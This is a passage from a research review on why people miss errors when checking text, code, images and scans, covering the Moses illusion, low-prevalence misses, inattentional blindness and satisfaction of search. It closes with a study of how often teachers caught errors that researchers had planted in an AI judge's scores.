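| Medicine | 16 | +3.0 |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | +6.6 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | +13.9 |
| All | 200 | +4.7 |

The effects in the first two rows could easily be due to chance. Experience reading research didn't protect people, since raters who had read over 100 reports were no less impressed by the equation than raters who had read 10 to 100. Technical training may have helped, although graduates in different fields also differ in other ways.

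The overall effect was modest, at less than a quarter of a standard deviation. The experiment also measured ratings, not detection, and some raters may have noticed that the equation was out of place and decided to ignore it. The result therefore shows that technical display can lead people to rate a text more highly than it deserves, but not that it makes them worse at finding errors elsewhere in the text.

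Undergraduates in the eye-tracking experiment may have accepted flawed proofs partly because they paid too little attention to how the formulae fitted together. They spent 55% of their reading time on formulae, compared with 45% for the mathematicians. Both groups looked at the formulae for about six minutes, but the mathematicians spent longer on the words in between, which carry most of the logic. According to Inglis and Alcock, Healy and Hoyles found that school students expected teachers to give the best marks to algebraic arguments, even nonsensical ones.

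Complexity may also hide errors when it isn't on display. A spreadsheet normally shows the results of its formulas, not the formulas, so an inspector has to open cells one at a time. Across eight experiments with 982 participants in total, people found 63% of the errors, the same rate as Panko's students working alone. In an earlier paper, Panko reports that people inspecting programs catch only about half of the errors. These rates are higher than those of the BMJ's reviewers, but experimenters chose the errors in each case, and a wrong formula is a definite thing to find. Testing the effect of complexity itself would require planting the same error in a simple and a complicated version of one spreadsheet.

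### Where the classes overlap

Many errors belong to more than one class. Failing to check the number of vacation days is an omission, but the program is also nearly right, and noticing the problem takes some knowledge of how people abuse software. An omission can make a conclusion look stronger than it is, as when a paper doesn't say that an analysis was unplanned.

The same error can also belong to different classes for different people. A mathematician may easily spot a false step in a proof that a student would miss because of the notation. Even within one group of checkers, what they are looking for can matter as much as the error itself. The developers' success rate with the log file was 3% without an instruction and 46% with one. The percentages below come from different people doing different tasks, so they can't be used to rank the classes by difficulty.

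| Error class | Why it is hard | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions | Nothing in the text marks the gap | Fairly strong. Of 59 trial reports without allocation concealment, 9 gained it in review. 21% of reviewers found an unchecked quantity in code, but 65% found a missing check that allowed a famous attack. |
| Claims close to the truth | They agree with most of what the checker knows | Thin outside the laboratory. 52% found a bug that affected only an unusual case. Mathematicians reliably rejected clear mistakes but split 6 to 6 on a disputed proof. |
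| Contradictions between distant passages | The checker must remember one passage while reading the other | Very thin. 43% of Mahoney's reviewers mentioned an accidental one. |
| Conclusions stronger than the results | The checker must judge how much the results can support | Mixed. 68% missed one in a fake trial, but authors of 27 of 93 real reports toned down their conclusions in review. |
| Errors that need outside knowledge or context | The checker may lack the knowledge or not think to use it | Fairly strong. 21% of developers reported an unsafe method of protecting passwords, and 62% did when asked to look for security problems. |
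| Complexity and technical display | The checker can't follow the material, or is impressed by it | Indirect. A meaningless equation raised ratings by 4.7 points out of 100, with no gain among graduates in mathematics, science and technology. |

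## Why do people read past errors that contradict what they know?

Developers noticed an unsafe way of storing passwords far more often when asked to look for security problems, so many of those who missed it probably knew enough to find it. Psychologists have studied this kind of failure since 1981 by asking people questions that contain one wrong word. Their experiments favour the partial matching explanation, which says that readers compare a sentence only roughly with what they remember and accept it once enough of it fits. Expertise, payment and extra time each reduce the problem but don't eliminate it.

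### The Moses question

The best-known of these questions is "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?" People usually reply "two", although they know the biblical story is about Noah. Erickson and Mattson introduced this question to psychology in 1981. They warned participants that some questions might contain a mistake and be impossible to answer. Participants still answered 52.3% of the four questions with a wrong name as if nothing were wrong, according to *Moses, money, and multiple-choice* (Speckmann and Unkelbach, 2020). Psychologists call this failure a semantic illusion. The illusion rate is the share of flawed questions that people answer as if they were sound.

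Ignorance can't explain the result, because Erickson and Mattson checked whether participants knew the right names and excluded the cases where they didn't. Speckmann and Unkelbach also tested participants' knowledge in an online experiment with 200 people and 40 questions, half of which contained an error. After the questions, they asked for each fact directly, such as which biblical figure took the animals onto the ark. Participants had missed the error in 54% of all the wrong questions, and in 52% of those where they could give the correct fact.

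People miss the wrong word only if it is close in meaning to the right one. When Erickson and Mattson replaced Noah with Nixon, the illusion disappeared. Smaller differences in meaning also matter. *Moses and the Ark* (Büttner, 2002), a doctoral thesis that tabulates two decades of these experiments, lists a Dutch study in which people missed closely related names 29% of the time and less closely related ones 16% of the time.

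In another Dutch experiment, van Oostendorp and Kok had participants first memorise pairs that linked an idea from the sentence with the wrong name. This raised the illusion rate from 17% to 32% for less closely related names and from 30% to 44% for closely related ones. A newly learned association can therefore make an error harder to notice.

Similar sound alone seems to matter less. Erickson and Mattson's participants missed names that only sounded like the right one 13.5% of the time on average, and one of the four names accounted for nearly all of those misses. In *The Moses, Mega-Moses, and Armstrong Illusions*, Shafto and MacKay found that people usually accept a question about what Louis Armstrong said when he first set foot on the moon. They attribute this to sound, but Büttner objects that Louis and Neil Armstrong were both famous Americans and that the surname alone fits the moon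 landing.

### Four explanations

People who answer a question containing a wrong name might notice the error and politely answer the question they think the speaker meant. They might read carelessly and never take in the name, or take it in but fail to retrieve the fact it contradicts. Or they might have both the name and the fact available but compare them too loosely. *Partial matching in the Moses illusion* (Kamas, Reder and Ayers, 1996) describes how Reder and Kusbit tested these explanations in 1991.

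To test the politeness explanation, Reder and Kusbit told some participants to ignore wrong words and answer the intended question, and others to reject any question that contained a wrong word. Participants who answered the intended question were faster and made fewer mistakes. If people normally noticed the wrong word and chose to overlook it, rejecting the question should have been easier, since it doesn't require overlooking anything.

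Speckmann and Unkelbach weren't fully convinced by this test, because answering the intended question may just be people's usual, low-effort way of responding. They therefore offered multiple-choice answers that always included "can't say", which made rejecting a question as easy and acceptable as answering it. The 98 students in their first experiment still fell for 49% of the wrong questions. They chose "can't say" for about one in ten of the sound questions and four in ten of the wrong ones, so they had understood what the option was for. Asking people to judge statements as true or false also leaves little room for politeness, and it still produces the illusion, although less often. Erickson and Mattson's rate fell to 26.5% when they turned their questions into statements.

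If people miss the error because they read carelessly and skip over "Moses," they should spend less time on that word. Reder and Kusbit showed questions one word at a time, and participants pressed a button to see the next word. Participants spent slightly longer on the wrong word when they missed the error than when they caught it. This rules out skipping the word, though it doesn't show that people thought much about its meaning.

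Trouble retrieving the relevant facts doesn't seem to explain why people miss these errors. Reder and Kusbit had participants study the facts, such as that Noah took two animals of each kind on the ark, shortly before the questions. Participants then knew more answers and gave them faster, but they were hardly any better at noticing errors. Across two of the experiments, the illusion rate (how often people missed the error) was 31% for facts they had studied and 35% for those they hadn't.

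This left partial matching as the only remaining explanation. Ruling out three others is weaker support than a direct test, since there could be a fifth. But partial matching also correctly predicted that readers would miss related names more often than unrelated ones, and that learning to associate a wrong name with the story would make it harder to notice.

### One question, step by step

Kamas and colleagues think of memory as a network of linked concepts. Reading a word activates its concept, and the activation spreads along the links to related ones. The total amount is limited, so the words in a sentence have to share it. Someone who reads the Moses question would go through roughly these steps:

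1. "Animals", "each kind" and "Ark" have strong links to the story of the ark, so activation builds up there.
2. "Moses" also receives some activation. Part of it spreads to the ark story, because Moses resembles Noah in being an old, bearded man from the Bible with a story about water. The rest goes to things that are true only of Moses.
3. If the activation at the ark story passes a threshold, the reader accepts the story as a match for the question.
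4. The reader finds the missing detail in the story, which is the number of animals, and answers "two". At no point has the reader compared "Moses" with the name in the story.

In an example from Kamas and colleagues, "Moses" normally receives a sixth of the activation, but a quarter when something emphasises the name. To extend the example with invented numbers, suppose the other words pass all their activation to the ark story, "Moses" passes on 60% of its share, and the threshold is 88% of the total.

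| Name in the question | Its share of the activation | Part of that share reaching the ark story | Total at the ark story | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noah | 1/6 | 100% | 100% | Reader accepts, correctly |
| Moses | 1/6 | 60% | 93% | Reader misses the error |
| Nixon | 1/6 | 0% | 83% | Reader notices the error |
| MOSES, in capitals | 1/4 | 60% | 90% | Reader misses the error |
| Moses, just after a question about the sea he parted | 1/6 | 20% | 87% | Reader notices the error |

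Capital letters draw attention to everything about Moses, including what he has in common with Noah, so the total activation falls only slightly. A question about parting the sea draws attention to something Noah never did, so less of the activation from "Moses" reaches the ark story, and the match fails.

Kamas and colleagues argue that memory could hardly work without such a loose process, because what we meet is rarely identical to what we stored. They cite a man known as S., who made a living from his extraordinarily exact memory but had trouble recognising people's faces, or their voices on the telephone, because these kept changing.

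### Does it help to tell people to look harder?

Kamas and colleagues tried several ways to get people to notice more errors. Unlike earlier researchers, they also counted how often people rejected sound questions, so they could separate sensitivity (how well people tell wrong questions from sound ones) from the response criterion (how readily they object).

In the first experiment, students studied the facts beforehand with either the critical word ("NOAH") or the answer ("TWO") in capitals. The illusion rate was 24% for the "NOAH" group and 33% for the "TWO" group. But the "NOAH" group also rejected more sound questions, and the two groups did not differ significantly in their ability to tell wrong questions from sound ones.

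The table shows results from the later experiments. The values of d′, the measure of sensitivity, are averages of individual scores, so they can't be calculated exactly from the rates beside them.

| What the experiment changed | Detection rate | False alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| People only looked for errors and didn't have to answer | 40% → 62% | 5% → 11% | 1.70 → 1.62 |
| The critical word in the question was in capitals | 48% → 62% | 4% → 9% | 2.34 → 2.23 |
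| The same, with a check on what people knew | 53% → 66% | 4% → 6% | 2.43 → 2.54 |
| The previous question was about something that set the wrong name apart | 47% → 59% | 4% → 3% | 2.46 → 2.95 |

The experiment in the first row is the closest test of telling a reviewer to be careful. One group had to answer the sound questions and reject the wrong ones, while the other only had to mark each question "distorted" or "normal". The second group took longer over each question and caught many more errors, but they also raised twice as many false alarms and were no better at telling wrong questions from sound ones. They still marked 38% of the wrong questions "normal", even though the analysis included only facts they knew.

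Capital letters did slightly better. Kamas and colleagues' main measure of sensitivity, A′, rose a little in both experiments with capitals, although d′ did not. People also became more inclined to object whenever they saw a word in capitals. Even when the wrong word was in capitals, they missed the error a quarter of the time.

Only the last method clearly raised sensitivity to errors without also making people significantly more inclined to object. Before the Moses question, some participants had to answer "What sea did Moses part?" They then missed fewer errors, and said in debriefing that they hadn't realised there were different types of question. Asking which religions study Moses's story, a question that applies equally to Noah, made no difference.

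This suggests that a general instruction to be careful may mostly lead reviewers to object more often, which can be worthwhile if false alarms take little effort to check. Asking about a specific possible error seems a more promising way to raise sensitivity, although the checklist in the code review experiment asked such questions and made no significant difference.

General instructions may still have a small benefit that these experiments were too small to detect. Most comparisons used data from between 27 and 52 students, and Kamas and colleagues calculate that they would have needed about 500 people to confirm differences in sensitivity as small as the ones they saw. Van Jaarsveld, Dijkstra and Hermans had more success with instructions in 1997. According to Büttner's table, their participants missed 18.3% of the errors when the instructions stressed accuracy and 32.9% when they gave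 accuracy and speed equal weight. People can evidently decide to let fewer errors through, but the share of errors they miss doesn't show whether they became more sensitive or just readier to object.

### Focus and context

People miss far fewer errors when the sentence puts the error in focus. Brédart and Modolo asked French speakers to judge statements as true or false. When the sentence focused on the wrong name ("It was Moses who took two animals of each kind on the Ark"), they missed 9.2% of the errors. When it focused on something else ("It was two animals of each kind that Moses took on the Ark"), they missed 34.1%. Kamas and colleagues point out that the experiment had no matching true statements, so part of the difference could again come from a change in response criterion.

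An error in a subordinate clause is also easier to miss, because readers tend to treat the clause as background and take it for granted. For example, Baker and Wagner wrote a sentence about the supposed benefits of bloodletting that mentioned only in passing that doctors used rats for it. Doctors actually used leeches. In one of their experiments, people underlined anything false in short paragraphs. They found 80% of the errors in main clauses and 69% of those in subordinate clauses.

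This experiment is useful because it used connected text, while most of the others used isolated sentences. People still missed between a fifth and a third of the errors, even though finding them was the whole task. There is little evidence about texts as long as a manuscript.

Context can also hide an error by making it seem to fit. In a short questionnaire on social issues, Barton and Sanford asked where the survivors of a crash should be buried. For a bicycle crash, 73% to 93% of people noticed that survivors should not be buried, depending on the wording, but for a plane crash only 26% to 46% did. Plane crashes usually kill people, so readers expect to hear about burial. In a related experiment, only 23% objected to burying "the surviving dead", a self-contradictory phrase.

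### Expertise, money and time

Even readers who know a subject well don't seem to always use that knowledge when they meet an error. Cantor and Marsh (2017), in *Expertise effects in the Moses illusion*, tested graduate students in biology and history on questions from both subjects. One question asked in which US state the forty-niners were searching for oil, when they were looking for gold. The students knew to watch for errors, and they missed fewer in their own subject than in the other one. But they still missed some, even when the wrong words were bold and underlined.

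Speckmann and Unkelbach tested whether people would do better if errors cost them money. In two experiments with 613 students in total, one group gained 30 cents for each correct answer and lost 30 cents for each wrong one, for a maximum of €12 over 40 questions. Another group gained or lost 15 cents per answer, and a third received only a flat fee.

| Average response to the 20 wrong questions | No incentive | 30 cents per question |
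|---|---|---|
| Answered as if the question were sound | 8.92 | 7.78 |
| Rejected the question, correctly | 8.75 | 9.13 |
| Chose "don't know" | 1.75 | 2.37 |

Paying participants, at an average cost of roughly €4 per person, led them to fall for about one fewer error per twenty questions. It did not significantly increase correct answers. Participants mainly became more cautious and chose "don't know" more often, which carried no penalty. Laziness therefore explains little of the illusion, unless €12 was too little to make students try.

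Extra time helps people notice errors more than payment does, but most people who miss an error at first still miss it when given more time. In *Moses illusions, fast and slow*, Beucler, Voudouri and De Neys (2025) tested the popular view that the first, intuitive answer is wrong and only slow thinking can correct it. They asked 100 people to answer each question twice. The first time, people had five seconds to answer while remembering a pattern of crosses, which left them little capacity for reflection. The second time, they could think for as long as they liked.

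People caught 20.4% of the errors at the first attempt, within five seconds, and 35.9% at the second, after reflection. They were right both times on 19.2% of the questions that contained an error and corrected themselves on 16.7%, so they had already caught more than half of the second-attempt total at the first attempt. They missed the error both times on 62.9% of these questions. Reflection corrected only about a fifth of the answers that had started out wrong.

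Beucler and colleagues also asked people how confident they were in their answers. People who missed the error in a question were less confident, even in their hurried first answer, than people who correctly answered a question without an error. They seem to have sensed that something didn't fit, but either couldn't say what or didn't think it worth acting on. A reader's slight unease may therefore be informative even if they raise no objection.

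### How missed errors turn into remembered facts

Reading a question that contains an error can change what people later say is true. Kamas and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants saw a question with the wrong name, the right name or no name ("How many animals of each kind were taken on the Ark?"). Several minutes later, they answered a direct question about who took the animals. They gave the wrong name 13.8% of the time if they had seen it earlier, compared with 2.7% if they had seen the right name and 3.3% if they had seen none. For the questions that fooled people most often, participants who had seen the wrong name repeated it 21.5% of the time.

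Partial matching may explain why readers later repeat errors they missed. A reader who accepts "Moses" as part of the ark story strengthens the existing link between the two, so "Moses" then comes to mind first. Kamas and colleagues expected the effect to fade with time, and results after a delay of minutes are weak evidence of what a reviewer would believe a month later. Cantor and Marsh found that expertise helps here too, as graduate students were less likely to repeat errors from their own field.

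The effect also complicates the usual check on participants' knowledge. If researchers wait until after the Moses question to ask who took the animals onto the ark, some people who already knew the answer will say "Moses". The researchers will then discard them as ignorant, even though they are among the people the question fooled most. Kamas and colleagues conclude that this makes their published illusion rates too low.

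### From trick questions to manuscripts

Someone who falls for the Moses question won't necessarily miss a wrong claim in a scientific paper, but the errors in these experiments should be easier to find than the errors a reviewer faces. Most participants knew that some questions were wrong, and in many experiments half the questions were, whereas a reviewer may not expect any particular sentence to be false. The facts were common knowledge, and each question was short enough to take in at a glance. If people miss a quarter to a half of the errors under these conditions, a specialist reading twenty pages of dense argument could well miss some too. Partial matching is also thought to be part of ordinary understanding, so reviewers presumably can't switch it off.

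On the other hand, a trick question directs attention away from the error. It asks for a number and takes the name for granted, while a reviewer's job is to check whether the claims are true. Erickson and Mattson found that the illusion rate was about half as high with statements, which are closer to what reviewers read. Büttner also found that questions fooled people more than statements did. When he had people compare illusion sentences with samples of real writing, they rated the two significantly differently on several scales. Experimenters choose sentences that produce the illusion, so the rates in these studies don't show how common such sentences are in a manuscript.

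Reviewers also have far more time than people answering trivia questions in a laboratory. Reviewers in the BMJ's training trial spent nearly two hours on a paper, and they could look up facts, which the laboratory participants were not supposed to do. Beucler's experiment suggests that rereading alone would catch only a minority of missed errors, but looking something up replaces the loose comparison with an exact one. Being able to look up a claim only helps if the reader has some reason to doubt it.

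It seems reasonable to apply the direction of these results to reviewers, but not the percentages. A false claim that is close to the truth is probably harder for a reviewer to notice than an absurd one, particularly if it appears in passing and fits what the reviewer expects. Experience and effort probably help but don't solve the problem. These conclusions apply best to errors that conflict with something the reviewer already knows, such as a well-known result reported with the wrong drug or the wrong direction of effect.

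The experiments with Moses and Noah apply less well to the other kinds of error that reviewers miss. Someone who doesn't know that MD5 is unsafe has no stored fact for the code to contradict. When a number on page 2 conflicts with a table on page 14, the reader has to remember the number, which they may never have learned the way they learned about Noah. An omission contains no wrong word. Readers might accept an incomplete description of a trial because it matches most of what such descriptions usually contain, which would be a form of partial matching, but the experiments didn't test that.

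## How do rarity, expectation and early stopping make checkers miss more?

Research on the Moses illusion has mostly varied the error or the sentence around it, but the checker's situation matters too. People miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, when they are looking for something else, and when they have just found another error. Most of the evidence comes from people searching images, such as X-rays and pictures of luggage, but there is also some evidence from text for each effect.

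### When errors are rare

In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people search for targets in pictures somewhat like airport baggage scans. Participants missed 7% of the targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one in a hundred did, according to *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007). Psychologists call this increase in misses the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* lists later experiments that found it with letters, skin lesions and road hazards, among other things.

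One likely reason is that people adopt a stricter response criterion when there is little to find. *False feedback increases detection of low-prevalence targets in visual search* suggests that searchers try to make about as many misses as false alarms. Suppose someone checks 1,000 statements with a sensitivity (d′) of 2. With a neutral criterion, which favors neither answer, they miss 16% of the wrong statements and object to 16% of the correct ones. The table compares this criterion with one that produces equal numbers of misses and false alarms.

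| Wrong statements per 1,000 | Neutral criterion | Equalising criterion | Detection rate with the equalising criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 79 misses, 79 false alarms | 79 misses, 79 false alarms | 84% |
| 100 | 16 misses, 143 false alarms | 39 misses, 39 false alarms | 61% |
| 10 | 2 misses, 157 false alarms | 7 misses, 7 false alarms | 32% |

Few people would keep raising 157 false alarms to catch eight errors. The stricter criterion reduces total mistakes from 159 to 14, which makes it reasonable if a miss does no more harm than a false alarm, but a bad choice if a single missed error could be disastrous.

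The same arithmetic applies to someone checking the output of an AI system that is mostly right. If the system improves from 100 wrong statements per 1,000 to 10, the number that get past the checker falls from 39 to 7, but the checker catches only about a third of the errors instead of well over half. Experiments in which half of the items are wrong may therefore overstate the share of errors the same people would catch in ordinary use.

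Fleck and Mitroff doubted that people really fail to see rare targets. They asked 20 young adults to look for a tool among toys, birds, clothes and other objects, and let half of them correct their previous answer by pressing a key.

| Share of pictures with a tool | Missed, no corrections allowed | Missed, corrections allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

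Fleck and Mitroff conclude that people often noticed the tool only after pressing "absent" out of habit. Their participants answered in under three seconds on average, over 1,400 pictures. Someone reviewing a document has much longer to change their mind, so this habit should cause fewer of their misses.

But rarity also seems to affect experts who take their time. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 100 mammograms, half of them showing cancer, into the normal work of 14 radiologists. They spread the mammograms over nine months, so only about 1% of all the cases the radiologists saw were cancers. The radiologists missed 30% of the inserted cancers. Later, six of them read the same 100 mammograms in a single session, where half the cases were cancers, and missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic.

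False alarms were also lower in the clinic, at 20% compared with 27%, though the difference was not statistically significant. A stricter criterion would explain the direction of both changes, but by the formula for d′, that alone would have reduced false alarms to about 10%. The radiologists may also have been somewhat worse at telling cancers from healthy cases in the clinic, perhaps because they ended their searches sooner, although with 50 healthy mammograms the gap could be chance. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that a clinic and a laboratory differ in more than the number of cancers, but argue that motivation, at least, should have been higher with what seemed to be real patients.

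Boredom may also explain why people miss rare targets. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) compared 60 people searching for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials, and attributed most misses of rare targets to wandering attention. If this is right, breaks and shorter sessions might help checkers more than advice about how readily to object.

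The closest evidence from text is an experiment with questions like the one about Moses. *Memory and the Moses illusion* (Bottoms, Eslick and Marsh, 2010) varied how many of the questions contained a wrong statement. Participants missed many of the errors but caught more when errors were more common, though they may only have become more willing to object.

It is also unclear what counts as rare in a long document. A journal reviewer may expect nearly every manuscript to have a serious flaw but few of its sentences to be false. Expecting a flaw should make the reviewer more willing to object, but expecting few false sentences should make them less suspicious of any given sentence.

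One kind of error can be rare even where errors are common. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A reader who often corrects an AI system's wrong dates might still miss a kind of error they have rarely seen it make.

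Rarity can sometimes have the opposite effect. As examples of a category become scarce, people may widen the category and start objecting to things they used to accept. *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026) examines whether feedback determines which effect occurs. Feedback can't be essential to the low-prevalence effect, since Fleck and Mitroff found it without giving their participants any. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes that effect as particularly stubborn, which is one reason for planting known errors to keep checkers alert.

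### When the checker is looking for something else

In an experiment by Simons and Chabris, people watch a video and count how often a team in white shirts passes a ball. Halfway through, someone in a gorilla suit walks into the game, and about half of the viewers don't notice. Psychologists call this inattentional blindness, the failure to notice something visible but unexpected while concentrating on another task.

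Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013) tried the same thing with 24 radiologists, who were searching five sets of lung scans for nodules (small growths). The last set contained an image of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024) reports that 20 of the 24 missed it, and that more than half of those 20 had looked straight at it.

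Radiologists also miss unexpected signs of disease. In an experiment after the gorilla study, 50 radiologists looked for lung nodules in scans. The last scan also showed a large breast mass and swollen lymph nodes. Two thirds did not report the mass, and 30% did not report the lymph nodes. Hults and colleagues caution that this may not be inattentional blindness in the strict sense, because radiologists know that a scan can contain other problems and may have kept some attention free for them. The distinction matters little to someone who relies on the report, because the findings are missing from it either way.

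Hults and colleagues also describe a study of MRI scans from 60 patients with known lesions. Neuroradiologists doing a routine reading missed the lesions in 21 patients. When the researchers told two radiologists to look for that kind of lesion, they found at least one lesion in an average of 55.5 of the 60 patients. Similarly, the developers found far more security problems when they were told to look for them.

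Doctors can also miss out-of-place sentences when they read text. In *Don't blink*, Kates, Perche and colleagues (2021) gave 90 physicians four written radiology reports, with three minutes for each, and asked them to describe any abnormalities. One report, on a scan of the body, contained a sentence that didn't belong. For some physicians it described a normal eye examination, and for others it was a line from the television series *Doctor Who* that began "Don't blink". Only 22% picked out the sentence about the eyes, while 75% picked out the television quote.

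This resembles the finding that people notice Nixon on the ark but not Moses. A misplaced medical sentence fits a medical report better than a line of science fiction does. But the comparison isn't entirely fair, because the physicians had to list abnormalities and the eye examination was normal, so some may have noticed it and seen no reason to write it down. Kates and colleagues also found that participants who noticed the stray sentence rarely acted on it, and only one mentioned contacting the radiology department.

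What checkers are looking for can also determine which checks they make. Yanai and Lercher (2020), in *A hypothesis is a liability*, gave students invented data on the body mass index of 1,786 people and the number of steps each had taken in a day. Plotting steps against body mass index produced a picture of a waving gorilla. One group of students had to test three specific hypotheses, such as whether men and women differed in their average number of steps, and say whether they could conclude anything else. The other group only had to say what they concluded from the data.

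The odds of finding the gorilla were 4.8 times as high for students without a hypothesis as for those with one. The comparison covered only 33 students (p = 0.034), so the true effect could be much smaller or larger. Many of the students with hypotheses never plotted the data, because they could answer their questions without doing so. Unlike the radiologists, these students never had the gorilla in front of them.

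*The data-hypothesis relationship*, a critique of the experiment, questions what missing an irrelevant gorilla has to do with missing a scientific insight. In their reply, *The data-hypothesis conversation*, Yanai and Lercher describe the design as a homage to the original gorilla video. The critique's objection is reasonable if the question is how scientists make discoveries, but it is weaker when applied to reviewers, because a gorilla in a plot presented as real people's step counts would be strong evidence that somebody had made up the data.

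These results suggest that giving checkers specific questions, like the one about parting the sea, could have a drawback. A question that helps people notice one error may make them less likely to notice, or even look for, anything it doesn't mention.

Experience doesn't reliably stop people from missing things. Robson and Tangen (2023), in *The invisible 800-pound gorilla*, hid a gorilla in a fingerprint and found that professional analysts were more likely than novices to miss it when it was large. They think this reflects the analysts' skill at filtering out what doesn't matter for matching prints. But in a simulated traffic stop that Hults and colleagues describe, 58% of police trainees missed a gun on the dashboard, compared with 33% of experienced officers. Experience probably helps people most with dangers they have learned to watch for.

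### After the first error

Radiologists who find one abnormality in an image become more likely to miss a second. Adamo, Gereke and colleagues (2021), in *From “satisfaction of search” to “subsequent search misses”*, report that such misses account for up to a third of certain kinds of radiology reading errors. Researchers typically measure the effect by comparing two versions of the same X-ray, one with only the original abnormality and one with an added nodule. If radiologists do worse on the original abnormality when the nodule is present, the nodule must be the cause.

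The oldest explanation, from the 1960s, is that radiologists feel satisfied after the first find and stop too soon. The evidence for it is mixed. Berbaum and colleagues found that radiologists spent as long on images with two abnormalities as on images with one. If they had stopped at the first find, finding something early should have shortened the search. In laboratory searches, people rarely stop immediately after the first target. But those who search for less time afterward miss more second targets, and those who expect another target search for longer.

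Many of the misses happen while the radiologist is still looking. In one experiment with chest X-rays, radiologists had looked at about 90% of the abnormalities they missed. Finding the first target may use up attention or memory that they need for the second. This fits a finding that people searching for letters on a screen found more second targets when the first disappeared as soon as they found it. Finding one target may also lead people to look for more like it. They miss fewer second targets when the two are alike, but they still miss some when the two are identical. Adamo and colleagues conclude that none of these explanations covers all the results.

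Early laboratory studies probably exaggerated how much finding one target makes people miss a second. People tend to find the easier target first, so the second is usually harder, and this explains part of the drop in detection. Researchers analysed a single data set in several ways, and correcting for this bias reduced the effect from 1.63 standard deviations to 0.95, which is still large.

A small study suggests that finding one error in written material can also make people miss a second. For an undergraduate thesis, *Visual Search Array Structure and Satisfaction of Search Errors* (2018), Gloskey tracked people's eye movements as they looked for misspelled words among correct ones. Those who found an easy misspelling first searched less thoroughly afterwards and were more likely to miss a harder one. It made no difference whether the words were in a line or scattered. The result supports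 the old idea that people search less carefully after a success, although checking the spelling of separate words is very different from checking an argument.

Missing a second error after finding the first is different from deliberately stopping at a fatal flaw. Radiologists are supposed to report everything important, and they still miss second abnormalities, so asking reviewers to list every error might not solve the problem. Correcting the first error and then rereading might help. In one laboratory experiment, when people later saw the same display with the first target removed, they found the second target as often as they found one that appeared alone.

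### Looking but failing to see

Wolfe, Kosovicheva and Wolfe (2022) try to explain many of these failures together in *Normal blindness*. They argue that four features of normal vision cause people to miss things in plain view.

People can't identify everything in front of them. Their eyes rest on one spot for about a quarter of a second before moving. Even at the fastest rate researchers consider plausible, 40 to 50 items a second, people can identify only 8 to 12 items in that time, and more may be in view.

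Secondly, people can attend to an item and still miss it, because recognising it takes time. On this account, the brain gathers evidence about an item until it can identify it, or until a time limit runs out and attention moves on. Some things take longer to recognise than others. In one experiment, people searched for specific objects, such as a particular shoe, and for anything in certain categories, such as any fruit. When the specific objects were much more common, people missed the category targets at seven times the rate of the specific ones. Wolfe and colleagues think people had learned from the easy targets to move on too quickly.

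Third, people come away with the impression that they saw the whole scene. They experience a best guess about what is there, so nothing seems to be missing. People also need more evidence to notice unlikely things, which usually prevents mistakes but makes a gorilla in a lung scan harder to notice. Finally, attention goes to whatever resembles the target. A radiologist looking for small white nodules is less likely to notice a large black gorilla, and viewers of the basketball video notice the gorilla more often when they are watching the team in black.

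In this account, when targets are rare, people start out closer to deciding that an item is harmless, and they give up sooner on the whole search. The account is less specific about why finding one target makes people more likely to miss another.

Wolfe and colleagues extend their argument to proofreading. Misspellings are rare among the words on a page and the reader wants to finish, so the reader should miss some for the same reasons that a screener misses a rare weapon. The analogy works better for misspellings than for false claims, because a misspelled word looks wrong, while the wrong word in the Moses illusion, "Moses", looks normal. Moving on too soon doesn't seem to explain that illusion, since people who miss the wrong word don't hurry past it. Limits on what people can see in a glance also don't explain why reviewers miss omissions.

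If misses are partly due to chance, as Wolfe and colleagues argue, a second reader will catch some of the errors the first one missed. The benefit will be smaller if both readers have learned to expect few errors or are looking for the same things.

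## How well do people catch errors planted in AI output?

People caught 44% of the errors planted in AI output in one recent experiment and about a third in another. Reviewers of manuscripts and code often do no better, so these rates alone don't show that people check machines less carefully than they check each other. Wrong advice from an AI makes doctors' diagnoses worse, but so does wrong advice that seems to come from a colleague, and by about as much. The style of AI output may be a separate problem, since people tend to overlook wrong facts in confident, well-written answers.

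### Experts checking an AI's scores

In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) built an AI judge that scores teaching videos from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. To test whether people would notice when it was wrong, they first had 12 people with teaching experience score 12 videos on their own. In a second round, the raters saw the AI's score and reasons for each quality, rated how much they agreed from 1 to 5, and could revise their own scores.

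The researchers had changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points, which is a fairly large error. They told the raters that the AI could be wrong and that they should verify its scores, but not that anyone had tampered with the scores. They kept only the 26 planted errors that a rater could have verified from the video itself.

A rater counted as catching an error if they marked their agreement as 1 or 2. The raters caught 44% of the planted errors and raised false alarms on 10% of the scores that were correct or nearly correct.

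| Planted error | Detection rate |
|---|---|
| AI's score too high (9 errors) | 51% |
| AI's score too low (17 errors) | 40% |
| Changed by 2 points | 29% |
| Changed by 3 points | 41% |
| Changed by 4 points | 55% |
| All 26 | 44% |

Because Dong and colleagues counted false alarms, we can estimate the raters' sensitivity (d′) and response criterion (c). The pooled rates give a d′ of about 1.1 and a c of about 0.7, so the raters could tell wrong scores from correct ones moderately well but were reluctant to object. With the same sensitivity and a neutral criterion, they would have caught about 71% of the errors but also objected to 29% of the correct scores.

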